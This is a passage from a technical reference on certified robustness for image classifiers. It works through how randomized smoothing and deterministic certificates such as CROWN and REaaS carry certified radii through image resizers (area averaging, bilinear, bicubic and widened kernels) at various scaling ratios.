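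Randomized smoothing needs so many samples that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, also objects that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The claim about needing many more samples seems overstated. When all 100,000 votes agree, tightening the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy changed little with the error rate. However, some chance of error remains no matter how many samples one takes.

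### Twice the width, twice the radius

A fixed L2 radius is less impressive on a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also stay recognisable under more noise. In their example, a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5 is easy to recognise at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

They state this precisely in Proposition 7. For any smoothed classifier for small images, with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′, one can construct a smoothed classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high. The new classifier gives a large image the same label that the original classifier gives its 2 × 2 average, with twice the certified radius.

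For the proof, let the new base classifier average each 2 × 2 block and pass the result to f′, and let the new noise level be 2σ′. Each resized value now contains the mean of four independent noise values, each with variance 4σ′². The variance of that mean is

(4 × 4σ′²) / 4² = σ′².

So f′ receives the small image with noise from the same distribution as before, and the vote shares and label don't change. Only σ has changed in the radius formula, and because it has doubled, the radius doubles.

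The same argument works for any block size. With s × s blocks and raw noise of standard deviation sσ′, the noise in each block's mean has variance s² × s²σ′² / s⁴ = σ′², and the radius grows by a factor of s.

The carry-back rule gives the same answer for every kind of L2 certificate, not only for smoothing. In this reference's notation, each row of W has s² entries equal to 1/s², and the rest are zero. The product of a row with itself is s² × 1/s⁴ = 1/s². Two different rows have no raw pixel in common, so their product is zero. Therefore

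WWᵀ = I / s²,

where I is the identity matrix. All the singular values of W equal 1/s, the gain is 1/s, and R = r / (1/s) = s · r.

Photographs rarely shrink by a whole-number factor. When three pixels in a row become two, the middle pixel contributes to both, and the rows of W are (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). These rows overlap, so WWᵀ is no longer a multiple of the identity, but the gain is still at its minimum. The argument for this is original to this reference. In one dimension, each row of an area-averaging matrix sums to 1, and each column sums to 1/s because a raw pixel splits its weight among the resized pixels it overlaps. The L2 gain of any matrix is at most the square root of its largest absolute row sum times its largest absolute column sum, which here is √(1/s). A uniform change reaches this bound. The gain in two dimensions is therefore 1/s, so R = s · r also holds for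 ratios such as 1.5 or 17.9.

### Noise on the photograph or on the tensor

An engineer certifying a pipeline with a resizer can add the noise before or after resizing. For area averaging at a whole-number ratio s, the two choices give the same certificate. Averaging turns noise of standard deviation sσ on the original image into independent noise of standard deviation σ, so the vote shares are identical. The radius on the original image is sσΦ⁻¹(p_A), either directly from noise added before resizing or by using the carry-back rule to multiply the downscaled radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by s. The two choices also agree for nearest-neighbour sampling, where WWᵀ = I, but the noise keeps its full strength and the radius does not grow.

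Adding noise to the tensor takes less computation than adding it to the raw image. For the 896-pixel photograph, each vote needs 150,528 random numbers instead of 2,408,448. It also avoids the problem of clipping raw pixels before they are averaged. Tensor noise of σ = 0.5 at s = 4 corresponds to raw noise of σ = 2.0, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the software clips the noisy pixels to that range before averaging, about four in five mid-grey pixels become pure black or pure white. The certificate remains valid because the clipping counts as part of the base classifier, but the network no longer receives the noise it was built for, and the leading class will probably win by a smaller margin.

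Both versions also cover changes of any size in the null space of W, which for area averaging are the changes that leave every block average the same. For example, if r = 0.5 and s = 4, then R = 2. A chequerboard of +20 and −20 grey levels added to the 896-pixel photograph has an L2 size of (20/255) × √2,408,448, or about 122. This is far larger than R, but the certificate still covers it because no block average changes (provided that no pixel leaves the valid range). The guarantee under area averaging is weakest against broad, smooth changes. If every value brightens by the same amount, the certificate covers only a third of a grey level.

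### When kernels overlap

Many resizers use overlapping kernels, so neighbouring resized pixels share raw pixels and their noise. After resizing, raw noise with standard deviation σ_raw has covariance σ_raw²WWᵀ, which is no longer diagonal. The certificate then depends on whether noise is added before or after resizing.

Of the attacker's change d, the resizer keeps only W⁺Wd. This part lies in the row space of W, the set of raw images that one can build by combining its rows. A classifier smoothed with raw noise therefore treats d exactly as it treats W⁺Wd, and its certificate covers

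{ d : ‖W⁺Wd‖ ≤ σ_rawΦ⁻¹(p_A) }.

The cross-section of this set is round, whereas tensor noise gives the ellipsoid described earlier.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for Gaussian noise with any covariance, the overlap between the noise distributions around an image and around its perturbed version depends only on the Mahalanobis norm of the perturbation. This norm measures the change in each direction relative to the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. When the rows of W are linearly independent, the Mahalanobis norm of the tensor perturbation Wd under the resized noise is ‖W⁺Wd‖ / σ_raw, so this result gives the same set as above.

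The toy classifier from earlier, which asks which of two resized pixels is brighter, shows the difference. With the widened triangular kernel, the rows of W are (3, 3, 1, 0)/7 and (0, 1, 3, 3)/7, and

WWᵀ = (1/49) × [19, 6; 6, 19].

The two noise values have a correlation of 6/19, or about 0.32. Suppose the raw noise has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels. The difference between the resized pixels is 7.14 levels, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 10 × √26/7 = 7.28. The comparison selects the correct pixel with probability Φ(7.14/7.28) = 0.837, and the certified raw radius is 10 × Φ⁻¹(0.837) = 9.81 levels.

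That is the true distance to the decision boundary, whereas converting the certificate on the downscaled tensor into one for the original image gave only 7.07. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing always gives the exact distance for a linear classifier with two labels, and such a classifier stays linear when an area-averaging resizer is placed in front of it. Adding the noise to the original image before resizing therefore certifies the resizer and the network together, as suggested earlier.

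A neural network may not benefit in the same way. Overlapping kernels leave noise that is relatively strong in coarse patterns and weak in fine ones, and the vote shares depend on how the network classifies images with that noise. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when they trained the base classifier with a different noise level from the one used in the vote. A network trained on independent noise could similarly lose certified accuracy under correlated noise, and the owner would then have to retrain it before raw noise helped.

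### Which array a published radius describes

To carry a radius back to the original image, one needs to know which array received the noise. Image networks usually expect each colour channel to be standardised, by subtracting the channel's average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step, so their radii use ordinary pixel values from 0 to 1. They call these "original coordinates", which refers to the pixel scale, not to the original photograph. Their ImageNet divisors are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so a radius of 0.5 would become roughly 2.2 if measured after standardising.

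The phrase therefore refers to the units of the pixel values, not the number of pixels. The paper specifies whether noise is added before or after standardising, but not whether it is added before or after resizing or cropping. Its example pictures and its discussion of resolution use 224 × 224 images, so its ImageNet radii most likely describe a ball around a 224 × 224 tensor. Anyone applying one of these radii to a photograph should find the line in the evaluation code that adds the noise and treat every linear step before it as part of W. A crop before the noise is added only deletes rows of W, so it cannot raise the gain, and changes outside the crop have no effect.

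The certified array can be much smaller than the network's input. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certify a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. They shrink each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, add the noise, and then enlarge the noisy picture to the 384 × 384 pixels that the model needs. For 100 pictures, their best method guarantees with 90% confidence that the smoothed estimate changes by no more than six years within an average L2 radius of 2.152.

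This radius applies to the 64 × 64 array. The enlargement comes after the noise, so it counts as part of the base model and needs no correction. Spread over 12,288 values, the radius allows a typical change of 4.9 grey levels per value. Treating it as a radius around the 384 × 384 input would give 0.8 levels, which is too small by a factor of six. The reduction to 64 pixels comes before the noise, so it does need a correction. For example, if area averaging had reduced a face image from 256 pixels wide to 64, the raw radius would be 4 × 2.152, or about 8.6. Zhang and Frank give their radii in "pixels", meaning the L2 norm of pixel values between 0 and 1, not a count of changed pixels.

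Many current ImageNet systems denoise the image before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses a denoiser built for 256 × 256 images, which implies that the noise is added at that size, whatever input size the classifier takes. The same L2 radius allows about an eighth less change per pixel value at 256 × 256 than at 224 × 224.

### What current classifiers certify

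Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on 500 ImageNet images, when no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reported 74%.

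Their system adds noise, removes most of it in one step with a diffusion model (a network trained to recover pictures from noise), and classifies the result. The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier, so the radius formula applies unchanged. The denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly, which slightly distorts the pictures it passes to the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes these distortions especially likely to cause misclassification and train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

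| Tensor radius r | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 | Raw radius under area averaging, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 2 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | 8 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | 12 |

The last column was calculated for this reference. If every photograph is shrunk by a factor of four per side, area averaging multiplies every certified radius by four. A system that certifies 74% of the downscaled images at radius 0.5 therefore also certifies 74% of the originals at radius 2.

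The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The strongest earlier method in the same comparison scored 68%, or six fewer images. The improvement since 2019 is much too large to be due to chance, though part of it comes from bigger networks. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million, while the 2019 system used a far smaller network, ResNet-50.

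### Why the L-infinity radius does not grow

A smoothing certificate also covers small changes to every value at once. If each of n values moves by at most ε, the L2 size of the change is at most ε√n, so an L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of r/√n. For a 224×224 colour tensor and r = 0.5, the L-infinity radius is 0.5/388, or about a third of a grey level.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if a noise distribution guarantees a given L-infinity radius for every possible base classifier, its variance on at least 99% of an image's n values must grow in proportion to n. Equivalently, at a fixed noise level, the certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks like 1/√n. Adding Gaussian noise and dividing the L2 radius by √n is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do. They conclude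 that as images get larger, the necessary noise will eventually overwhelm the picture.

Proposition 7 is compatible with the requirement that Blum and colleagues prove, although it seems to point the other way because it lets the noise grow with the image without reducing accuracy. Under area averaging, the raw noise has standard deviation sσ, so its variance grows by a factor of s², as does the number of values. This growth meets the requirement, and the network still receives a recognisable picture because averaging removes the extra noise. The L-infinity radius still does not grow, because R/√N equals r/√n when R = s · r.

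For nearest-neighbour sampling, converting the L2 radius to L-infinity before carrying the certificate back gives a larger bound. The tensor's bound of a third of a grey level then applies to the photograph unchanged. Carrying the L2 radius back first and then dividing by √N would give only a twelfth of a level at s = 4, because that calculation also counts changes to pixels that the resizer never reads.

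Blum and colleagues tested their scaling rule by enlarging the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten categories, to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64. They raised the noise in proportion to the width, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and trained a separate network for each size. The three curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius were similar, as the rule predicts. But enlarging a picture adds no detail, so the experiment could not show whether a sharper photograph tolerates more noise than its downscaled copy. Blum and colleagues suggest, as future work, getting around their result by reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing. Downscaling does this, but a smaller picture also tolerates less noise, as the hummingbird example shows, so some of the benefit is lost.

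Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of two grey levels per value, which at 32 × 32 pixels requires an L2 radius of 0.435. At 224 × 224, the same change requires a radius of 3.04, close to the radius in the last row of the table, where the 2025 system certifies 29%. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per picture and noise of at most 1.0, which limits their radii to about 3.2. At 256 × 256, two grey levels require a radius of 3.48, so they could not certify any picture against that change, even if every vote agreed.

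## A bilinear resizer in front of a certified encoder

Some companies sell access to an encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. A customer then trains a small classifier on those features. Qu and colleagues designed REaaS (robust encoder as a service), a service of this kind that also helps the customer certify the classifier. The customer's pictures can be any size, but the encoder accepts only one size, so the server puts a bilinear resizer in front of the encoder and includes it in the certificate.

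The customer never sees the encoder's weights but can still certify their own classifier on the features, by any method, and obtain a feature radius R_F. The label stays the same as long as the features move by less than R_F in L2. Because attackers change the picture rather than the features directly, REaaS has a second interface. The customer sends it the picture and R_F, and the server returns a radius R such that no change to the picture smaller than R can move the features by R_F or more.

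This takes two queries per test picture. Smoothing over an ordinary feature service would take 100,000, one for each noisy copy. Qu and colleagues measured about 74 seconds of server time per CIFAR-10 picture for that method, against one second for REaaS. A REaaS customer who prefers smoothing adds the noise to the features on their own computer. Others have since certified classifiers built on much larger pretrained encoders. For example, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) does so for ImageNet without changing the encoder's weights.

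### Searching for the radius

The server finds R by binary search. It starts with the range from 0 to 10, takes the midpoint ρ, and computes an upper bound on how far the features can move when the picture changes by up to ρ. If the bound is below R_F, ρ is safe and the search continues in the upper half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. After 14 rounds the range is narrower than 0.001, and the server returns the lower end.

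The bound comes from CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. In many networks the only non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU's input z is known to stay between −1 and 3, its output is at least z and at most ¾(z + 1). CROWN replaces every ReLU with a pair of linear bounds like these and works backwards from a feature to the image, which bounds the feature above and below by linear functions of the pixel values. Within an L2 ball of radius ρ, a linear function a·x + c differs from its value at the centre by at most ρ‖a‖₂, so a formula gives upper and lower bounds on the feature over the whole ball.

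The lines make the bound loose. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.75, and such errors build up over the layers. However, CROWN is fast. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas an exact method could take hours for a network with 300. The verifier α,β-CROWN still builds on the same linear bounds, but it also optimises the choice of lines and splits hard problems into cases, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). A service built today could probably return larger radii for the same encoder.

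REaaS loses some more when it combines the features. For each feature i, let mᵢ be the larger of its greatest possible rise and fall. The server's bound on the movement of the whole feature vector is

√(m₁² + m₂² + … + m_d²),

as if one change to the picture could push every feature to its own extreme. Take an encoder that simply copies two pixels. A change of size ρ moves the two features by at most ρ in total, but each of them could move by ρ on its own, so the bound is √2 ρ and the server returns 0.71 R_F where R_F would be correct. Qu and colleagues prove that CROWN is exact for each feature of a single linear layer, but that proof does not cover the combination. Their encoder has 256 features. For a linear encoder of that size, the returned radius could be up to √256 = 16 times too small.

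In measurements, the whole two-stage procedure reduces the certified radius much less. On CIFAR-10, applying CROWN to the encoder and classifier together gives an average radius of 0.157, and going through the interface gives 0.138. Both figures are for an encoder trained to have small singular values. With an ordinary encoder, going through the interface gives 0.012.

### The resizer as a first layer

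The server resizes a picture of the wrong size with what Qu and colleagues call standard bilinear interpolation, and treats the resize matrix W as the encoder's first layer. CROWN and the binary search then run on the network that includes W, so R applies directly to the customer's picture.

For some resizers one can work out exactly what the extra layer does. The following argument is this reference's own. Suppose that the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, so that WWᵀ = g²I. A linear function a·y + c of the resized tensor becomes (aW)·x + c on the raw image, and

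‖aW‖² = aWWᵀaᵀ = g²‖a‖².

So at raw radius ρ, each bound in the network with the resizer equals the bound at tensor radius gρ in the network without it. If the search stops at r for the tensor, it stops at r/g for the raw image, to within its tolerance of 0.001. CROWN's looseness reduces both radii by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio.

When a bilinear resizer with common settings halves the width of a picture, it averages separate 2 × 2 blocks, so it satisfies the condition. Its gain is then 1/2, so the radius for each picture should double exactly.

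### The rescaling experiment

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling with an encoder that takes 32 × 32 pictures. They had trained it without labels on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 pictures are also 32 pixels wide, so the researchers resized them to make versions at 16 and 64 pixels, and the server brought each version back to 32. They report the average certified radius, which they show is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size. A picture that the classifier gets wrong therefore adds nothing to the average.

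| Width | s | Deterministic radius | Relative to 32 | Smoothing radius | Relative to 32 | Predicted factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/2 | 0.082 | 0.59 | 0.068 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.153 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.303 | 2.20 | 0.305 | 1.99 | 2 |

The carry-back rule predicts the factors in the last column. The result for smoothing at 64 pixels matches its prediction almost perfectly, and the other three results differ from theirs by between 10% and 19%.

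The main difficulty is that the encoder receives different tensors from the three versions. Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to 64 and shrinking it again does not restore the original. If both steps use ordinary bilinear interpolation, each pixel along a row becomes three quarters of itself plus an eighth of each neighbour, which blurs the picture slightly. The 16-pixel version has permanently lost three quarters of its pixels. The client's classifier also differs between sizes because it learns from the features of the version it will be used on.

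The deterministic result at 64 pixels is 0.303, which is above the limit of s · r derived earlier (0.276, with s = 2 and an average r of 0.138). If the resizer averages 2 × 2 blocks, W and loose bounds cannot explain the excess, so it must come from the blurred images and the retrained classifier. If the resizer uses a widened kernel instead, the kernel could also contribute, because it damps some changes by more than half.

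Comparing the two certification methods gives a sense of the other variation in these numbers. Although both use the same pictures, encoder and conversion from features to pixels, the deterministic radius is 21% larger than the smoothing radius at 16 pixels and 10% smaller at 32. Those differences must arise in the client's classifier and its feature radii. The noise level also matters, since choosing the best one raises the smoothing result at 32 pixels from 0.153 to 0.171. The experiment is good evidence for a factor of about two, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2.0 from 2.2.

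### Enlarging a small picture

The 16-pixel version needs a separate calculation because W has more rows than columns. The *Resize* specification in ONNX, a common format for exchanging neural networks, includes an example that uses bilinear interpolation to double the width and height of a 2 × 2 image. The top row, 1 and 2, becomes 1, 1.25, 1.75, 2. Each new pixel away from the edge of this row is three quarters of the nearest old pixel's value plus one quarter of the next nearest's.

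The constant-image limit, g ≥ 1/s, makes the gain at least 2 here. The inequality used for area averaging shows that it is also at most 2. Along each axis, the rows of the matrix sum to 1 and the columns to 2, so the gain is at most √2 per axis, or 2 over both axes. Hence R = r/2. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) proves the same factor for enlargement by copying pixels.

Per pixel, nothing has been lost, because the small picture has only a quarter as many values.

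Copying doubles the L2 size of every change, but bilinear enlargement doubles only the smooth ones. For example, away from the edges, interpolation reduces a chequerboard of +1 and −1 on the 16-pixel picture to ±1/4. The enlarged pattern covers four times as many pixels, so its L2 size is half the original. A certificate computed for the resizer and encoder together can therefore exceed r/2 when the encoder is sensitive to fine patterns. This may partly explain the deterministic factor of 0.59, but it can't fully explain it, because the smoothing results went through the same conversion and fell below one half.

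Enlargement also has no null space. *DUNE* (2026), which uses the same kind of interpolation to build protective noise for face photographs, proves that the interpolation matrix has full column rank, so every change to the small picture alters the large one. However, part of the certificate is wasted. A 16×16 colour picture has 768 values and the enlarged tensor has 3,072, so three quarters of the independent directions in the certified ball are changes that no small picture could produce.

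### Even and odd ratios

Qu and colleagues explain their result by saying that downscaling reduces the perturbation. This is right at s = 2, the only downscaling factor in the experiment. At other factors, whether the explanation holds depends on the kernel. With a fixed-width bilinear kernel, the certified radius does not keep growing as the original image gets larger.

In the usual pixel-centred convention, which ONNX calls half-pixel, the sampling point for resized pixel i (counting from zero) lies at raw position

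p = s(i + ½) − ½.

A fixed-width bilinear kernel averages the two raw pixels on either side of p, weighting each by its closeness to p. The calculation that follows is original to this reference.

If s = 2m is even, then p = 2mi + m − ½, which is halfway between two pixels, so each gets a weight of ½. In two dimensions, the resizer averages four pixels with weights of ¼, so the squared length of each row of W is 4 × (¼)² = ¼. No two rows use the same pixel, so WWᵀ = I/4 and the gain is ½.

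If s is odd, write s = 2m + 1. Then p = (2m + 1)i + m, a whole number. The sampling point falls exactly on a raw pixel, which gets all the weight, and the gain is 1. (The white wolf hidden in a picture of sheep worked so well for this reason, at s = 3.)

| s | Raw pixels read per block | L2 gain | R / r | R / r under area averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 | ½ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 of 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
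| 4 | 4 of 16 | ½ | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 of 25 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 of 64 | ½ | 2 | 8 |

The radius is 2r at s = 2, r at s = 3, and 2r again at s = 4. It stays at 2r for larger even ratios because each output pixel still averages only four original pixels, and an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on those four. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) shows the same effect in a picture of a circle shrunk by a factor of 8, where fixed-width bilinear resizing leaves jagged artefacts much like those of nearest-neighbour sampling. In L-infinity, R = r at every ratio because the weights are never negative.

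Most photographs shrink by a fraction. The sampling points then fall at various distances between raw pixels. At a distance f past a pixel the weights are 1 − f and f, and for s of 2 or more no two kernels overlap, so the gain over both dimensions is the largest value of (1 − f)² + f² among the resized pixels. Write s = a/b in lowest terms. If a and b are both odd, some sampling point lands exactly on a raw pixel and the gain is 1. Otherwise the nearest miss is 1/(2b), which gives

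gain = 1 − 1/b + 1/(2b²).

For square pictures reduced to 224 pixels, small differences in the original width matter a good deal:

| Raw width | s | L2 gain | R / r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125/56 | 0.982 | 1.02 |
| 640 | 20/7 | 0.867 | 1.15 |
| 672 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 896 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

At 500 pixels, the gain of 0.982 applies to only a few resized pixels, those whose sampling point almost coincides with a raw pixel. The rest mix neighbouring raw pixels more evenly, so a joint certificate like the one REaaS computes could be noticeably larger than 1.02r.

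### The settings behind the word "bilinear"

The fixed-width kernel with pixel-centred coordinates is a common default. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* uses it for bilinear resizing unless the user turns on antialiasing, which makes the result match that of Pillow's widened kernel. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.ops.image.resize* also leaves antialiasing off by default.

Other coordinate conventions change the gain. The resize layer in NVIDIA's *Resize* documentation defaults to the asymmetric convention, p = s · i. When s is a whole number, so is p, and linear interpolation then copies single pixels, even at s = 2, which gives a gain of 1. A third convention, align-corners, places the first and last sampling points exactly on the corner pixels. A change to a corner pixel reaches the resized image undiminished, so the gain is again 1 for any s of 2 or more. Two engineers could therefore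 both report bilinear resizing from 64 pixels to 32, with the same network and the same r, but have raw radii that differ by a factor of two.

The REaaS results at 64 pixels are near 2r, which rules out the conventions that copy single pixels. The results fit a pixel-centred bilinear kernel, area averaging and a widened kernel about equally well, because all three have a gain of about ½ at s = 2.

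Enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures to 96 pixels would separate them. With pixel-centred bilinear interpolation, the middle pixel of each enlarged group of three is an exact copy of the original, and the downscaler reads only that pixel. The encoder would therefore receive the original 32-pixel picture unblurred, and the average deterministic radius should again be 0.138. Area averaging should give a radius roughly three times as large, about 0.41.

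The same question affects radii that Qu and colleagues have already published. Before their main experiments they reduced every dataset to 32 pixels with the standard bilinear method, but they do not name the library. Pictures in STL-10, another of their datasets, are 96 pixels wide, so s = 3. With the Tiny-ImageNet encoder, the average STL-10 radii on the 32-pixel tensor are 0.090 for deterministic certification and 0.143 for smoothing. If the resizer had a fixed-width, pixel-centred kernel, the radii for the 96-pixel originals are the same but spread over nine times as many values, so the typical change the deterministic certificate allows per value drops from 0.41 of a grey level to 0.14. With area averaging, the same tensor radii would have given 0.27 and 0.43 on the originals. But area averaging would also have produced different tensors, so anyone who switched to it for the larger radii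 would have to certify the pictures again.

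## Bicubic and widened kernels

The resizers covered so far have no negative weights, so an L-infinity certificate carries back to the raw image with R = r. Bicubic resizing has negative weights, which make R smaller than r. With a common bicubic resizer, a certificate that lets every tensor value move by eight grey levels guarantees only about five on the raw image.

### The cubic kernel

A bicubic resizer with a fixed-width kernel combines four raw pixels in each direction, or sixteen in all. Keys (1981), in *Cubic Convolution Interpolation for Digital Image Processing*, derived the family of kernels that common libraries still use. A raw pixel at distance t from the sampling point gets the weight

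k(t) = (a + 2)|t|³ − (a + 3)|t|² + 1 for |t| ≤ 1,

k(t) = a|t|³ − 5a|t|² + 8a|t| − 4a for 1 < |t| < 2,

and zero beyond that. Two cubic pieces have eight coefficients between them. Keys required the kernel to equal 1 at its centre and 0 at distances 1 and 2, and to have no kinks, which gives seven equations. The remaining freedom is the parameter a, which is also the slope of the kernel at distance 1.

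Rifman and Bernstein had earlier used a = −1. Keys chose −0.5 because it is the only value for which the interpolated curve matches the first three terms of the signal's Taylor series. Both −0.5 and −0.75 are common today, according to ONNX, whose own default is −0.75. Modular's *cubic_kernel* also uses −0.75, to match PyTorch and OpenCV. Modular calls this a Catmull-Rom variant, but that name normally refers to −0.5, so checking the value of a is safer than relying on the name.

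Suppose the sampling point lies a fraction f of the way from one raw pixel to the next. The two outer pixels of the four then have weights

a·f(1 − f)² and a·f²(1 − f),

which are negative whenever a is. Halfway between pixels, with a = −0.5, the four weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. An MIT online textbook chapter, *Resampling*, describes the negative parts as a mild built-in sharpening. They exaggerate the contrast between a pixel and its surroundings, and they do the same to an attacker's perturbation.

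### Why the L-infinity radius shrinks

The gains in the rest of this section were calculated for this reference from the published kernels. Suppose an attacker may change each raw value by at most ε. One resized value then changes by the sum of wⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the change to raw value j and wⱼ is its weight in the resized value's row of W. The attacker maximizes this sum by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The total is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the L-infinity gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W.

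For the cubic kernel, the two outer weights add up to a·f(1 − f) and all four add up to 1. The absolute weights therefore add up to

1 + 2|a|·f(1 − f),

which is largest at f = ½, where it equals 1 + |a|/2. With a = −0.5 that is 1.25. In two dimensions the gain is 1.25² = 1.5625, and

R = r / 1.5625 = 0.64 r.

With a = −0.75, the one-dimensional sum is 1.375, the gain is about 1.89, and R is about 0.53 r. A certificate of eight levels on the tensor becomes 5.1 levels on the raw image with a = −0.5 and 4.2 levels with a = −0.75.

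With a = −0.5, the attack that reaches this gain raises the four middle pixels and the four corners of a 4 × 4 block by 64 levels and lowers the other eight pixels by 64, which brightens the resized pixel by 100 levels.

Negative weights can also push a resized value outside the valid range. For example, a row of pixels (0, 255, 255, 0) gives 287 at its midpoint. PyTorch warns of this overshoot and clips it automatically for 8-bit images. Clipping makes the resizer non-linear, but the carry-back rule still holds because clipping two numbers to the same range never moves them further apart.

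### L2 behind a fixed-width cubic

At s = 4, with pixel-centred coordinates, every sampling point lies midway between two raw pixels, and the four-pixel windows fit side by side without overlapping. The rows of W are therefore perpendicular, and the gain is the length of one row. In one dimension its square is

2 × (9/16)² + 2 × (1/16)² = 164/256 = 0.641.

This square is also the two-dimensional gain, so R is about 1.56 r. A fixed-width bilinear kernel gives a larger R, 2r, even though it reads four pixels per block and the cubic reads all sixteen. Reading more pixels increases R only if the weight is spread over them, and the cubic puts more weight on the middle four than the bilinear kernel does.

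In an example from Quiring and colleagues, an image-scaling attack at this ratio fails under a four-pixel kernel because the attacker has to alter every pixel. But the alterations are very uneven. The smallest change to the original image, in L2 norm, that brightens one resized pixel by 100 levels raises the middle four pixels by 77, lowers the eight along the sides by about 9, and changes the corners by 1. Nearly all of its norm comes from the middle four, which are also the pixels a bilinear resizer would read. Under bilinear resizing, each of them would have to rise by the full 100.

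The choice of cubic matters in both norms. *Resampling* describes a wider family with two parameters, which includes Keys's kernels, a compromise by Mitchell and Netravali, and the cubic B-spline, which has no negative weights but blurs the picture. For fixed-width versions at s = 4:

| Cubic kernel | Outer and inner weights | L2: R / r | L-infinity: R / r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −1 | −0.125, 0.625 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
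| a = −0.75 | −0.094, 0.594 | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| a = −0.5 | −0.063, 0.563 | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| Mitchell–Netravali | −0.035, 0.535 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| B-spline | 0.021, 0.479 | 2.17 | 1 |

A sharper kernel gives a smaller raw radius for a given r, but the sharper tensor might have a larger r if it is easier for the network to classify.

As with bilinear resizing, the radius stops growing as the photograph gets larger. At s = 6 or 8 the weights are the same as at s = 4, so R stays at 1.56 r. At s = 2 neighbouring windows overlap, which raises the gain to about 0.78 and lowers R to 1.28 r. At odd whole-number ratios Keys's kernel copies single pixels, as the bilinear kernel does, so R = r in both norms.

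Fractional ratios combine the two worst cases. When a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224, some sampling points land almost on a raw pixel, which raises the L2 gain to nearly 1, and others land almost midway between two, which raises the L-infinity gain to nearly 1.5625. The guarantees with a = −0.5 are therefore R = r in L2 and R = 0.64 r in L-infinity.

### Widened triangles

Pillow's *Resample.c* widens a kernel by dividing each pixel's distance from the sampling point by s before evaluating the kernel, and then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. For its bilinear filter the kernel is a triangle, 1 − |t|. At s = 4 this gives eight weights in each direction:

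(1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 5, 3, 1) / 32.

The windows are eight pixels wide but only four pixels apart, so each raw pixel lies under two of them. The overlap doesn't give an attacker extra total weight, because a pixel's two weights always add up to 1/4. A pixel with weight 7/32 in one window has weight 1/32 in the next, and one with 5/32 has 3/32. At any whole-number ratio s, a pixel a fraction t of the way from one sampling point to the next has weights (1 − t)/s and t/s, which add up to 1/s.

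The Schur test, the inequality used earlier for area averaging, bounds the L2 gain in terms of these sums. Let ρ be the largest absolute row sum and κ the largest absolute column sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the change in one resized pixel is at most ρ times the sum of |wⱼ|dⱼ² over its row. Summing over all rows gives each dⱼ² a total weight of at most κ, so ‖Wd‖² ≤ ρκ‖d‖² and the gain is at most √(ρκ).

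For the widened triangle, ρ = 1 and κ = 1/s, so the gain is at most √(1/s) in one direction and 1/s in two. By the constant-image argument, the gain is also at least this large. Away from the borders, a widened bilinear resizer therefore has the same L2 gain as area averaging.

At the borders, part of the window falls outside the picture, and Pillow enlarges the remaining weights when it divides them by their total. At s = 4 this raises the gain from 0.25 to 0.2507, so R is 3.99r instead of 4r. The effect was larger in the earlier four-pixel example because both windows crossed a border. Fractional ratios also change the sums, by a few per cent at most when s is above 2.

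All the weights are positive, so in L-infinity R = r.

### Widened cubics

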